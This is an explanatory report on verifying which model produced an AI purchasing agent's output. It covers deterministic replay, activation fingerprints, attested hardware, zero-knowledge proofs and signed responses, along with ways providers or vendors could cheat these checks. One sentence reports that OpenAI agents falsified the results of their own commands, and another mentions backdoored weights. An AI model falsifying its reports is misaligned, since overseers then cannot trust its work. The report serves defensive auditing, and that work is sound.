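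A model adds long lists of numbers in every layer, and the server's load affects the order in which it adds them. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch to use its processors efficiently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size determines how the software divides each sum into blocks. The same invoice can therefore produce slightly different scores at 9:40, when the server is busy, than at midnight.

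Rounding differences usually do not matter, because the leading token scores far above the others. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers may diverge. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

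The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and others, 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The researchers sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so that the software always chose the top-scoring token. They got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the basic operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of this method and 42 with an improved one.

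### Exact replay in 2026

The two most widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes based on this approach. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists support for many recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the model, the program and the load.

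Newer methods cause much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and that differences arise when the server switches between routines as the load changes. Their software chooses the routine in advance, which increases the delay by 4% to 17%. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed instead and reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%. *MarginGate* (2026) recomputes only the steps at which the leading tokens are nearly tied. For Llama 3.1 8B, recomputing 18.56% of the steps was enough to make the output repeatable.

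A company should test a deterministic mode before relying on it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact scores that vLLM and SGLang computed under different conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every test. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' deterministic modes failed in every category of test. One category is particularly important for audits because an auditor can save time by processing a finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it again token by token. In vLLM's deterministic mode with a common attention routine, the two procedures gave identical scores for Gemma at only 5 of 384 positions. Qin and colleagues also built a server whose scores matched in every test and supplied a machine-checked proof of its design, but the server was slower than both programs' standard modes.

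Such guarantees also apply to only one configuration at a time. An auditor whose processors differ from the provider's should expect small differences in the results and needs a check that tolerates them.

### Fingerprints that tolerate small differences

A hash is useless for comparing approximate results, because a change in the last digit of one number changes the whole hash. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a fingerprint from which an auditor can measure how far apart two computations are:

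1. While generating an answer, the provider looks at the activations in the model's last layer, a list of several thousand numbers for each token. After every 32 tokens, it selects the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least.
2. It stores their positions and values compactly, as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through these 128 points. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens.
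3. The auditor feeds the recorded input and output through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again.
4. The auditor compares its activations with the stored ones and accepts the answer if the differences are below set limits.

One limit allows the exponent, the part of a number that fixes its rough size, to differ from the auditor's in at most 38 of 128 stored values. In honest runs on different processors and with different software, at most 28 differed, compared with at least 125 when a different model had generated the text. The method also detected hidden changes to the prompt. When an instruction to praise tacos in every reply was added, at least 67 differed. Detecting such changes would be useful to the company, because a provider could use the right model but secretly add its own instructions.

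Ong and colleagues report no errors in their experiments, but they chose the limits after studying error statistics from the same experiments. They also say that small changes to the prompt or weights are harder to detect, and that the margin is small for a model run at lower numerical precision.

A dishonest provider can also get around the check by generating the answer with a cheap model, then running the expensive model once over the finished text to compute a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that activation fingerprints show that the activations match the text, but not that the model generated it. The paper also reports that a server can often process finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate new text, so this method could still save the provider money.

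Their answer is to check the choice of each token. Many servers draw a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, it can reproduce the random numbers and compute the gap between the highest total and the total of the recorded token:

gap = max_i (z_i + T·g_i) − (z_r + T·g_r)

Here *z* is a token's score, *g* is its random number, *T* is the temperature and *r* is the recorded token. Suppose the auditor's highest total is 8.80 for "transfer", while "pay" has 8.79 and "settle" has 5.10. If the provider's output contains "pay", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it contains "settle", the gap is 3.70, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

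In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides followed the agreed settings. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens was enough to distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the server's intermediate results at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The only extra data the provider has to store is the seed, but it could try many seeds until it got an answer it liked. The company should therefore choose the seed or agree with the provider in advance on a rule for choosing it.

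A payment request may contain only 50 tokens, too few to reveal a subtle difference. For such cases, Karvonen and colleagues offer a second method, which reduces the size of activations by multiplying them by a random matrix known to both sides. It detected heavy compression from two tokens. When the provider and the auditor used the same type of processor, it detected the lower-precision storage with less than half a byte per token. With one model running on different processors, it used 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that *TOPLOC* reached with 32. They recommend using both methods for critical applications, since the second checks the computation and the first checks the choice of tokens.

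Replay could also help detect edits to the vendor's transcript. Suppose the invoice showed the account ending in 4471, the model copied it correctly, and an employee later changed the output to 9026. A model copying a number from its input usually gives the correct digits nearly all the probability, so the altered digits would produce large gaps. But if the employee had also changed the invoice in the transcript, the replay would look normal. The auditor therefore needs a hash of the original input from the provider or another party.

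All these checks require the model's weights. Customers can run them on open-weight models, but only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, can run them on a closed model. Providers have their own reasons to run them, such as finding faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions.

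### How many payments to replay

Suppose the provider of the purchasing agent's model gives an independent auditor access to the weights. The provider sends the company a fingerprint with every answer, and the company stores it with the input, the output and the seed. The agent makes 200 payments a day, or 4,200 in a month of 21 working days. The auditor replays a random sample of the requests that led to these payments.

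The auditor's chance of finding at least one substitution follows from the formula for planted actions, with the bypass rate replaced by the share of substituted requests times the chance that a replay exposes one. If a replay exposes a substituted request 98% of the time, the auditor's chances in one month are:

| Share of requests substituted | 3 replays a day (63 a month) | 10 replays a day (210 a month) |
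|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 46% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 19% |

Three replays a day are enough to deter a provider that wants to save money, because substituting another model on 1% of requests saves very little, and the auditor would almost certainly detect even that within a year. The company should select the requests to replay only after it receives the fingerprints, so that the provider cannot know which ones the auditor will check.

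Random checks offer little protection for any single payment, since each has only a 1.5% chance of selection. The company could also have the auditor replay the four payments a day that exceed 40,000 euros, which would bring the total to 147 replays a month. At 3,500 tokens per request, that is about half a million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at typical prices. Renting machines large enough to hold the model would probably cost more, so it would be cheaper to replay the whole month's selection in one session.

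The company also has to plan for false alarms. If one honest request in a thousand fails the check, 147 replays a month will produce a false alarm about every seven months. One failure should therefore lead to more replays, not an accusation. Two independent failures in the same month would be stronger evidence, because an honest provider has only about a 1% chance of producing them.

The auditor should keep a copy of the weights and the serving software, or have a contractual right to use them later, because the provider may retire the model before anyone disputes a payment.

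## Proving the computation with hardware or mathematics

Replaying a sample of requests would expose a provider that often substitutes a cheaper model, but whoever replays them needs the weights, and the sample is unlikely to include the one payment that is later disputed. The company would prefer evidence that comes with every output and that a judge can check without the model. A processor can sign a statement about the software it is running, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof that particular weights produced the output.

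### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the machine's administrator never gets, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. On servers, the environment is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that such an environment can also produce signed evidence that it ran the code the customer wanted.

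Suppose the provider runs the purchasing agent's model in such an environment. In simplified form, remote attestation then works as follows:

1. The processor contains a secret signing key, and the chip maker has certified the matching public key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. Engineers call the result a measurement.
3. The company sends a random number that it has never used before, as a challenge.
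4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the challenge.
5. The company, or a verification service it trusts, checks the signature, the chip maker's certificate and the challenge. It then compares the measurement with that of a published build of the software.

Without the challenge, the provider could obtain a report on Monday while running the right software, switch to cheaper software on Tuesday, and keep presenting Monday's report. Tuesday's random number prevents this because a report made on Monday cannot contain it.

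A measurement is only a hash, so somebody has to establish which software it stands for. If the provider publishes its source code and build instructions, anyone can compile the program and check that the measurement matches. If the code is secret, the provider needs an auditor who has read it. The measurement also covers only the software loaded at launch, so it does not change if an attacker exploits a flaw later.

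The weights are usually too large to be part of the initial software, so they need a separate check. The measured program can hash the weight files as it loads them and reject any whose hash doesn't match an expected value. The attestation then covers the weights indirectly, provided the program contains this check.

Most of the computation takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel's and NVIDIA's systems work together. The main processor and the GPU each supply a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after someone has validated both. The hardware encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

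### Tying the attestation to one output

The provider could attest one honest machine and answer the company's requests from another. To prevent this, the attested program creates a new pair of keys inside the environment, and the processor includes a hash of the public key in its report:

report = Sign_chip(measurement, challenge, H(public key))

The program then signs a statement about every answer with the new secret key:

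statement = Sign_key(H(weights), H(input), H(output), seed, request number)

The company uses the public key to check the statement, the report to check the public key, and the chip maker's certificate to check the report. The secret key never leaves the protected memory, and the measured program uses it only to sign answers it has generated. A valid statement therefore links the payment request to the attested program and, through the program's own check, to the weights. The processor needs to issue a new report only when the program restarts or the company sends another challenge, and signing an answer takes well under a millisecond.

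In the payment dispute, the statement would expose an edited transcript. If the model had output the account ending in 4471 and a vendor employee had changed it to 9026, the hash of the output would no longer match. If another server had added an instruction to the prompt on its way to the model, the hash of the input would differ from that of the text the harness sent. The request number would reveal whether the vendor had submitted the same invoice five times and kept only the answer that suited it, because the company would see that four numbers were missing.

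### What protected GPUs cost

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine, with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off.

| Workload | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| One GPU, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

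Protection hardly affects the arithmetic. The slowdown comes from communication, because every instruction the main processor sends to the GPU has to travel through an encrypted channel. In a test that imitated generating one token, the software sent about 181 instructions separately, and the step took 6,358 microseconds with protection and 2,644 without it. When the software recorded all the instructions once and the GPU replayed them as a block, the step took 2,589 microseconds with protection and 2,500 without it. A company that measures a 35% slowdown should therefore check its software settings before giving up on the hardware.

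Both authors work for Confidential.ai, but academic results are similar. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as the inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable performance gap. However, the larger of its two models reached capacity with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on, so an operator close to full capacity might need extra machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

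### Private-inference services

Large companies already use attestation for consumer services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their measurements in a transparency log. The phone sends a request only to servers that attest to software in the log. Meta uses attested hardware for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

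These services aim to assure users that nobody else can read their requests. Helping a third party establish months later which model wrote a text is a different purpose that requires signed statements the customer can keep. Anthropic has also studied the technique, with the firm Pattern Labs. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic's summary of their joint report, describes tools for showing that only servers proven trustworthy can read certain data. It cites users' privacy and the protection of model weights from theft as reasons to adopt them.

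### TRACE, a standard record for attested agents

A verifier who receives reports from several chip makers and cloud companies has to handle several formats. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August.

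TRACE mostly combines existing standards, such as SPIFFE for naming agents and SCITT for the public log. *TRACE v0.1*, the software's download page on PyPI, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments.

| Part of the record | Contents in the sample | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE name | Who authorised the payment |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Who computed the hash |
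| Runtime | An AMD processor and its measurement | Where the machine is |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, and whether the software enforced them | Whether the rules were sensible |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whether the label is right |
| Tool transcript | A hash and the number of calls, three | The text of the calls, which someone has to keep |
| Build provenance | How the developer built the software, with its hash | Whether the software has flaws |
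| Appraisal | A verification service's favourable verdict | Whether to trust that service |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | Whether anyone reads the log |
| Key | The public key bound to the record | Whether anyone has stolen the secret key |

The hash of the weights needs careful interpretation because the sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. If an agent calls such a model over the internet, the processor that runs the agent's harness cannot measure weights on another company's servers. The provider would have to supply the hash, which would be only as reliable as the provider's claim unless the provider's own hardware had attested to it. The hash would be much stronger evidence if the model ran in the same protected environment as the agent.

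The sample also has inconsistent dates. Its issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, while its log entry is dated 23 June 2026. This doesn't matter in an illustration, but software that checks real records should compare the two.

The version of TRACE released in June 2026 is a preview that may change in incompatible ways. It supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that figure can include automated downloads and does not measure how many organisations use the records. The foundation's announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

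OPAQUE's marketing claims more than the record's contents justify. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that wide use of TRACE would let people limit agents' actions and "prove what they actually did." Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* reports the company's similar claim that an enterprise can now, for the first time, prove what its AI did. The sample record can show only that the attested software handled three tool calls with a certain transcript. If an agent bypassed that software to make a fourth call, the record would not include it.

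OPAQUE also cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. This is correct, and attestation could at least have shown METR which logging software ran.

### Physical attacks on attested hardware

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on trusted execution environments, each using a small device placed between the processor and a memory chip. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, TEE.fail, developed at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, worked against both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory.

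The attacks exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted version, so someone who observes the memory traffic can recognise repetitions and eventually work out secrets. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail equipment costs under 1,000 dollars. Earlier estimates for comparable equipment were around 170,000 dollars. The attacker also needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

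The most serious consequence for evidence is the theft of attestation keys, which the researchers extracted even from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the main processor. They could then run AI workloads without protection and still pass the check.

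Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither company plans to issue mitigations. Both consider attacks by someone with physical access to be outside the technology's scope. This position is reasonable when a hospital rents a server in a large cloud company's guarded building and worries mainly about other tenants or a curious administrator. It is less reassuring in the payment dispute, where the company suspects the provider, because a provider that owns its data centre has physical access to the machines and already controls the operating system.

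One stolen key can also undermine confidence in machines elsewhere. If the company accepts a report from any genuine processor, it can't tell whether the report comes from a guarded data centre or from a laboratory bench. The company can reduce this risk in several ways:

- It can accept only processors on a list kept by a cloud company that has no stake in the dispute. The provider would then need that company's help to tamper with a machine.
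- It can reject keys that the chip maker has withdrawn, though the maker first has to learn of the theft.
- It can have an auditor replay a few attested answers each month. If the hardware vouches for weights that did not produce the answers, a replay is likely to expose the mismatch.

### How to prove a computation mathematically

A mathematical proof needs no trusted chip. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, and then proves for each answer that the weights behind the fingerprint, given this input, produce this output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, name three building blocks that recur in these proofs: commitments, the sumcheck protocol and lookups. A typical system uses them as follows:

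1. **Commit to the weights.** The provider computes a short fingerprint and publishes it before answering any requests. It can no longer change the weights without changing the fingerprint, but it can later prove facts about the weights behind it.
2. **Turn the model into equations.** The provider expresses every multiplication, addition and rounding step as an equation between whole numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime number.
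3. **Prove the matrix products.** These make up most of a model's arithmetic, and the sumcheck protocol proves them without repeating them.
4. **Prove the other steps.** Exponentials and square roots are awkward to write as equations. The provider instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.
5. **Verify.** The company checks the finished proof against the input, the output and the fingerprint. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

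Sumcheck is the least intuitive part, but it is possible to follow a small case by hand. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, such as 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Suppose 3 and 5 are activations, 2 and 4 are weights, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The provider draws a straight line through each pair of numbers:

a(x) = 3 + 2x, so a(0) = 3 and a(1) = 5

b(x) = 2 + 2x, so b(0) = 2 and b(1) = 4

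The provider multiplies the lines to get g(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x² and sends it to the company. The company first checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, the claimed sum. Then it picks a random number, say 7, and computes g(7) = 272, which leaves the remainder 70. The provider has to show that a(7) × b(7) gives the same result, and here it does, since 17 × 16 = 272. The provider can't invent a convenient value for b(7), because it must prove that the value fits the weights it committed to.

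Now suppose the provider claims that the sum is 27. It needs a false formula that passes the first check, such as 6 + 11x + 4x². At 7 this gives 279, which leaves a remainder of 77 instead of 70, so the company detects the lie. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x, so a false one passes for at most 2 of the 101 possible random choices.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum with four terms needs two rounds and one with a million terms needs only 20. Real systems also pick each random number from far more than 101 possibilities. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses about 2¹²⁴ for this part of the proof, which makes it practically impossible for a false result to pass by chance.

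The exchange described above requires a company to be present to pick random numbers. In practice, the provider's software derives each "random" number by hashing everything in the proof up to that point. The provider cannot steer the result to its advantage, and the proof becomes a file that a judge can check years later.

Checking equations only by their remainders can let false ones pass. With division by 101, for example, 12 × 9 = 7 would pass because 12 × 9 is 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. A provider could exploit such cases to change a computation. Sable divides by 2,130,706,433, and Solberg proves that the numbers in Sable's equations always stay small enough to rule this out.

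### Splitting the proof, or checking only part of it

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides the work by transformer layer. The provider proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes. For example, the proof for layer 5 contains a hash of its input, which must match the hash of the output in the proof for layer 4. The provider can therefore compute all the proofs at the same time on different machines. Wang tested the method only on small models, and the largest complete layer that ran, with 128 numbers per token, took about 94 seconds on an ordinary processor.

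A verifier can skip most layers if it accepts less than near certainty of detecting cheating. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider first commits to the whole computation and then proves only some randomly chosen layers. The largest test, a single run, used a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. If the verifier checks 8 of the 80 layers, it has a 10% chance of finding a single altered layer, about a 91% chance of finding at least one if the provider altered 20, and certainty if the provider altered them all. Sampling is therefore good at detecting compression, which usually changes every layer, but poor at detecting a small, targeted change.

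The provider must not control the choice of layers. The main experiments derived that choice from the provider's own committed data, with no outside source of randomness, so a dishonest provider could keep changing the data until the choice missed the altered layer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks even less, following only a path of individual activations through the network. The provider commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer checks a proof of about 3.4 megabytes in 12 milliseconds. By comparison, in the paper's tests on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The faster method relies on weaker assumptions and is better suited to routine deterrence than to settling one disputed payment.

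### Proving speeds in 2026

Full proofs were impractical for large models until recently. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, or 0.39 seconds per token. Sable, published in November 2026, takes about 0.023 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion weights, though on a newer GPU.

Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, in the same month. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker among the problems it could solve, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The start-up Attestable had published alpha results in August, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

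| System | Largest model shown | Proving speed on one GPU | Size of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 tokens a second | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Yes, according to the company |

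The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. FlashProve's model uses only 16 billion of its weights for any one token, and the system reaches its speed by proving 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together. At that rate, a batch takes about three and a half minutes. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the most probable token after the window. For the purchasing agent, that could be a single piece of the account number. An option checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than checking whether each token was the most probable. Sable covers every token, the random draws and where the reply ends, so a provider cannot cut an answer short unnoticed.

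Proving is slow partly because the provider has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, far more than a GPU's memory can hold, so it processes the model layer by layer. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic with remainders. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic as calling the system "intermediate progress".

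Proof systems also need exact arithmetic. Ordinary servers round slightly differently from run to run, so proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most probable next token in Sable's version matches the standard version's at 86.3% of positions. The effect on useful work may be smaller than this suggests, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. Still, the proof applies only to the whole-number version, so it doesn't verify the answers customers receive if the provider serves them the standard version.

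Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model. At 200 payments a day, the purchasing agent would reach that number in 100 working days. FlashProve hides the weights, and Anthropic's collaborators proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They tested the software that carries out the protocol but did not prove it correct, so a programming error in the verifier could still let a false proof through.

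### Choosing between replay, hardware and proof

| | Replay by an auditor | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The output fits the auditor's copy of the weights, within a tolerance for rounding | A genuine chip ran the measured software, which signed the output | The committed weights, in their whole-number version, produced the output |
| Whom one must trust | The auditor | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and whoever reviewed the software | The cryptography and the authors of the verifier |
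| Who needs the weights | Provider and auditor | Provider only | Provider only |
| Cost per output | Up to one extra run of the model | 1–3% with tuned software | 41 to 95 times the normal computation |
| Largest model shown | 235 billion weights | 397 billion weights | 400.7 billion weights |

Attested hardware is the sensible default for most companies because it adds little to the price, covers every answer, and works with closed models. Replay is a useful check on the hardware, because an auditor who reruns answers could still catch a provider that faked its attestations with a stolen key. Proofs make sense when nobody trusts the provider's machines or when the evidence has to persuade strangers.

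Price is no longer the main obstacle to proving the computation behind valuable transactions. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The purchasing agent makes about 84 payments a month above 40,000 euros, each with a request of roughly 3,500 tokens. Proving these would cost around five dollars a month and produce 11 gigabytes of proofs. Proving all 4,200 monthly payments would cost about 270 dollars, but the proofs would fill more than half a terabyte.

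The provider might not have to make a proof when it serves each answer. Sable's version of a model always gives the same output for the same input and seed, so a provider that has saved these can prove an answer months later if someone disputes it. A provider that had secretly used another model usually couldn't. Proofs would then add almost no work in normal operation, but the company would need a contract that obliges the provider to keep the weights and produce a proof on request. It would also need a provider willing to serve the whole-number version.

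### A correct computation on false input

Suppose the company has a flawless proof that the contracted model received a certain text and output the disputed request to pay the account ending in 9026. The vendor can no longer blame a substituted model, and the provider can no longer claim that the output came from somewhere else. But the proof would be just as valid if a fraudster had altered the invoice, since the model would have copied the account number it received. It would also be valid if the harness had dropped the rule about the supplier register while summarising the conversation.

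A proof of inference also can't establish that a tool result is genuine. The model receives the bank's confirmation as text in its context window, and the proof covers only what the model computed from that text, whether it came from the bank or a faulty program. When OpenAI's agents falsified the results of their own commands, a proof of inference would have confirmed only that the models generated those commands.

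Neither a chip nor a proof can establish that the decision was good. The weights behind a published fingerprint might contain a hidden backdoor, and the provider could then produce a valid proof for an answer that an attacker had triggered. A model without a backdoor can also misread an instruction. Attestation and proofs would show that the model made the mistake, which helps to assign responsibility, but they would not have stopped the 48,000 euros from leaving the company's account.

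Someone with first-hand knowledge of the input therefore has to vouch for it. The supplier could sign its invoices, the bank could sign its confirmations, and attested harness software could check both signatures before placing the text in the context window. If the supplier had signed the invoice listing the account ending in 4471, a fraudster who changed the number would have invalidated the signature, and the harness could have stopped before calling the model.

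## Signing and marking what the model outputs

Attested hardware and mathematical proofs help only someone who has both the evidence and the exact text it covers. Once an output leaves the provider, it is ordinary text that anyone can copy or edit. If the vendor pastes the payment request into an email to the company's lawyer, the lawyer must rely on the vendor's claim about where it came from. A signature, a notary's record or a hidden mark can connect the text to its source.

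### Provider-signed responses

The simplest method is for the provider to sign every response with an ordinary key, which requires no special hardware or access to the weights. But whoever stores the response can replace anything the signature doesn't cover.

| Field left out | What someone could substitute |
|---|---|
| Input | The vendor gets the answer "Yes, the account matches" for a genuine invoice and presents it as the answer for a forged one |
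| Output | The vendor attaches any text it likes to a genuine request |
| Model version | The vendor uses a cheap model and charges the company for an expensive one |
| Time | The vendor presents an answer from March, before the supplier changed banks, as one from June |
| Settings | The vendor raises the temperature until an unusual answer appears, then reports the normal temperature |

A signature also needs to protect the boundaries between fields. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* describes a service that signs a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. The signed fields do not include the time or the settings. Suppose a prompt ends with "Which account should we pay? 9026", and the model continues with " is the number on the invoice." The vendor could move "9026" from the prompt to the start of the answer. The joined text would stay the same,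 so the signature would still be valid, but the model would appear to have chosen the account.

Hashing each part separately prevents this, because every hash has the same length. Phala, which sells access to models through attested hardware, signs a hash of the request and a hash of the response, but now recommends a fuller signed receipt. According to Phala's *Verify signature*, a successful audit of a receipt connects the exchange to a genuine attested gateway, but the evidence about the service behind the gateway varies by provider.

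*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed attachment that providers could add to their existing responses. The customer's software sends a random number with the request, and the provider signs hashes of the request, the random number and the response. The random number helps expose old responses passed off as new, and it stops outsiders from guessing a short request from its hash. The customer can also list settings that the request does not contain, so a server along the way can't add one of them unnoticed. If a trusted server has to change the request, for example to remove personal data, it signs a receipt that links the hash before the change to the hash after it.

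Many services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it, so Guan links the pieces in a hash chain. In simplified form:

c₀ = H(request), cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the final value and sends the signature with the last piece. Suppose the full answer is "Pay 48,000 euros only if the account ends in 4471", and someone cuts it off after "euros". The shortened answer has no valid final signature, so the customer's software can detect that something is missing.

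In Guan's prototype, checking a simple response took about half a millisecond, although the test ran on one machine with a simulated model. Guan stresses that the signature doesn't show which weights the provider used or whether it added hidden instructions. In the payment dispute, the signature would stop the vendor from inventing an output and the provider from denying one it had signed. A provider that had secretly used a cheaper model could still sign the wrong model name, but the company could then use that signed false statement against it.

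### Signatures that only the provider can check

Some large providers attach "signatures" to parts of their responses, but outsiders can't verify them. When a Claude model reasons before it answers, Anthropic returns the reasoning in a "thinking block". Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, explains that the block's signature field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers check that a Claude model generated it. Any readable reasoning in the block is a summary written by a different model.

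Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for Gemini. Gemini 3 models return an error if the harness omits this field during tool use. OpenAI's *WebSocket events* lists an encrypted version of the reasoning for conversations that OpenAI doesn't store.

These fields let a model continue its reasoning without letting the customer read or rewrite it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026) reported that Anthropic's field appeared to contain no true digital signature, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted unaltered blocks copied into unrelated conversations.

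Anthropic has since restricted where a block works. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its newest models accept a block only if it follows the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages as it did originally, and some accept it only from the account that produced it or a linked one. The check on earlier messages applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's help article of the same name says the purpose is to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission.

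This check could give an investigator a clue that a transcript was altered. If the model reasoned again after the bank's confirmation arrived, the new block would depend on the earlier payment request. If an employee of the vendor later changed the account number in the transcript and the investigator sent the altered conversation through the vendor's account, Anthropic's servers would reject it or discard the block. Acceptance would be much weaker evidence that the transcript was genuine, because the vendor could start a new conversation that already contained the false payment request and obtain a new, valid block.

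*Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies methods of governing AI systems in use, likewise concludes that Anthropic's and Google's fields let the provider authenticate its own data but do not prove its origin to third parties. It estimates that other providers could adopt such fields within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required them. Proof for third parties would need further technical specification.

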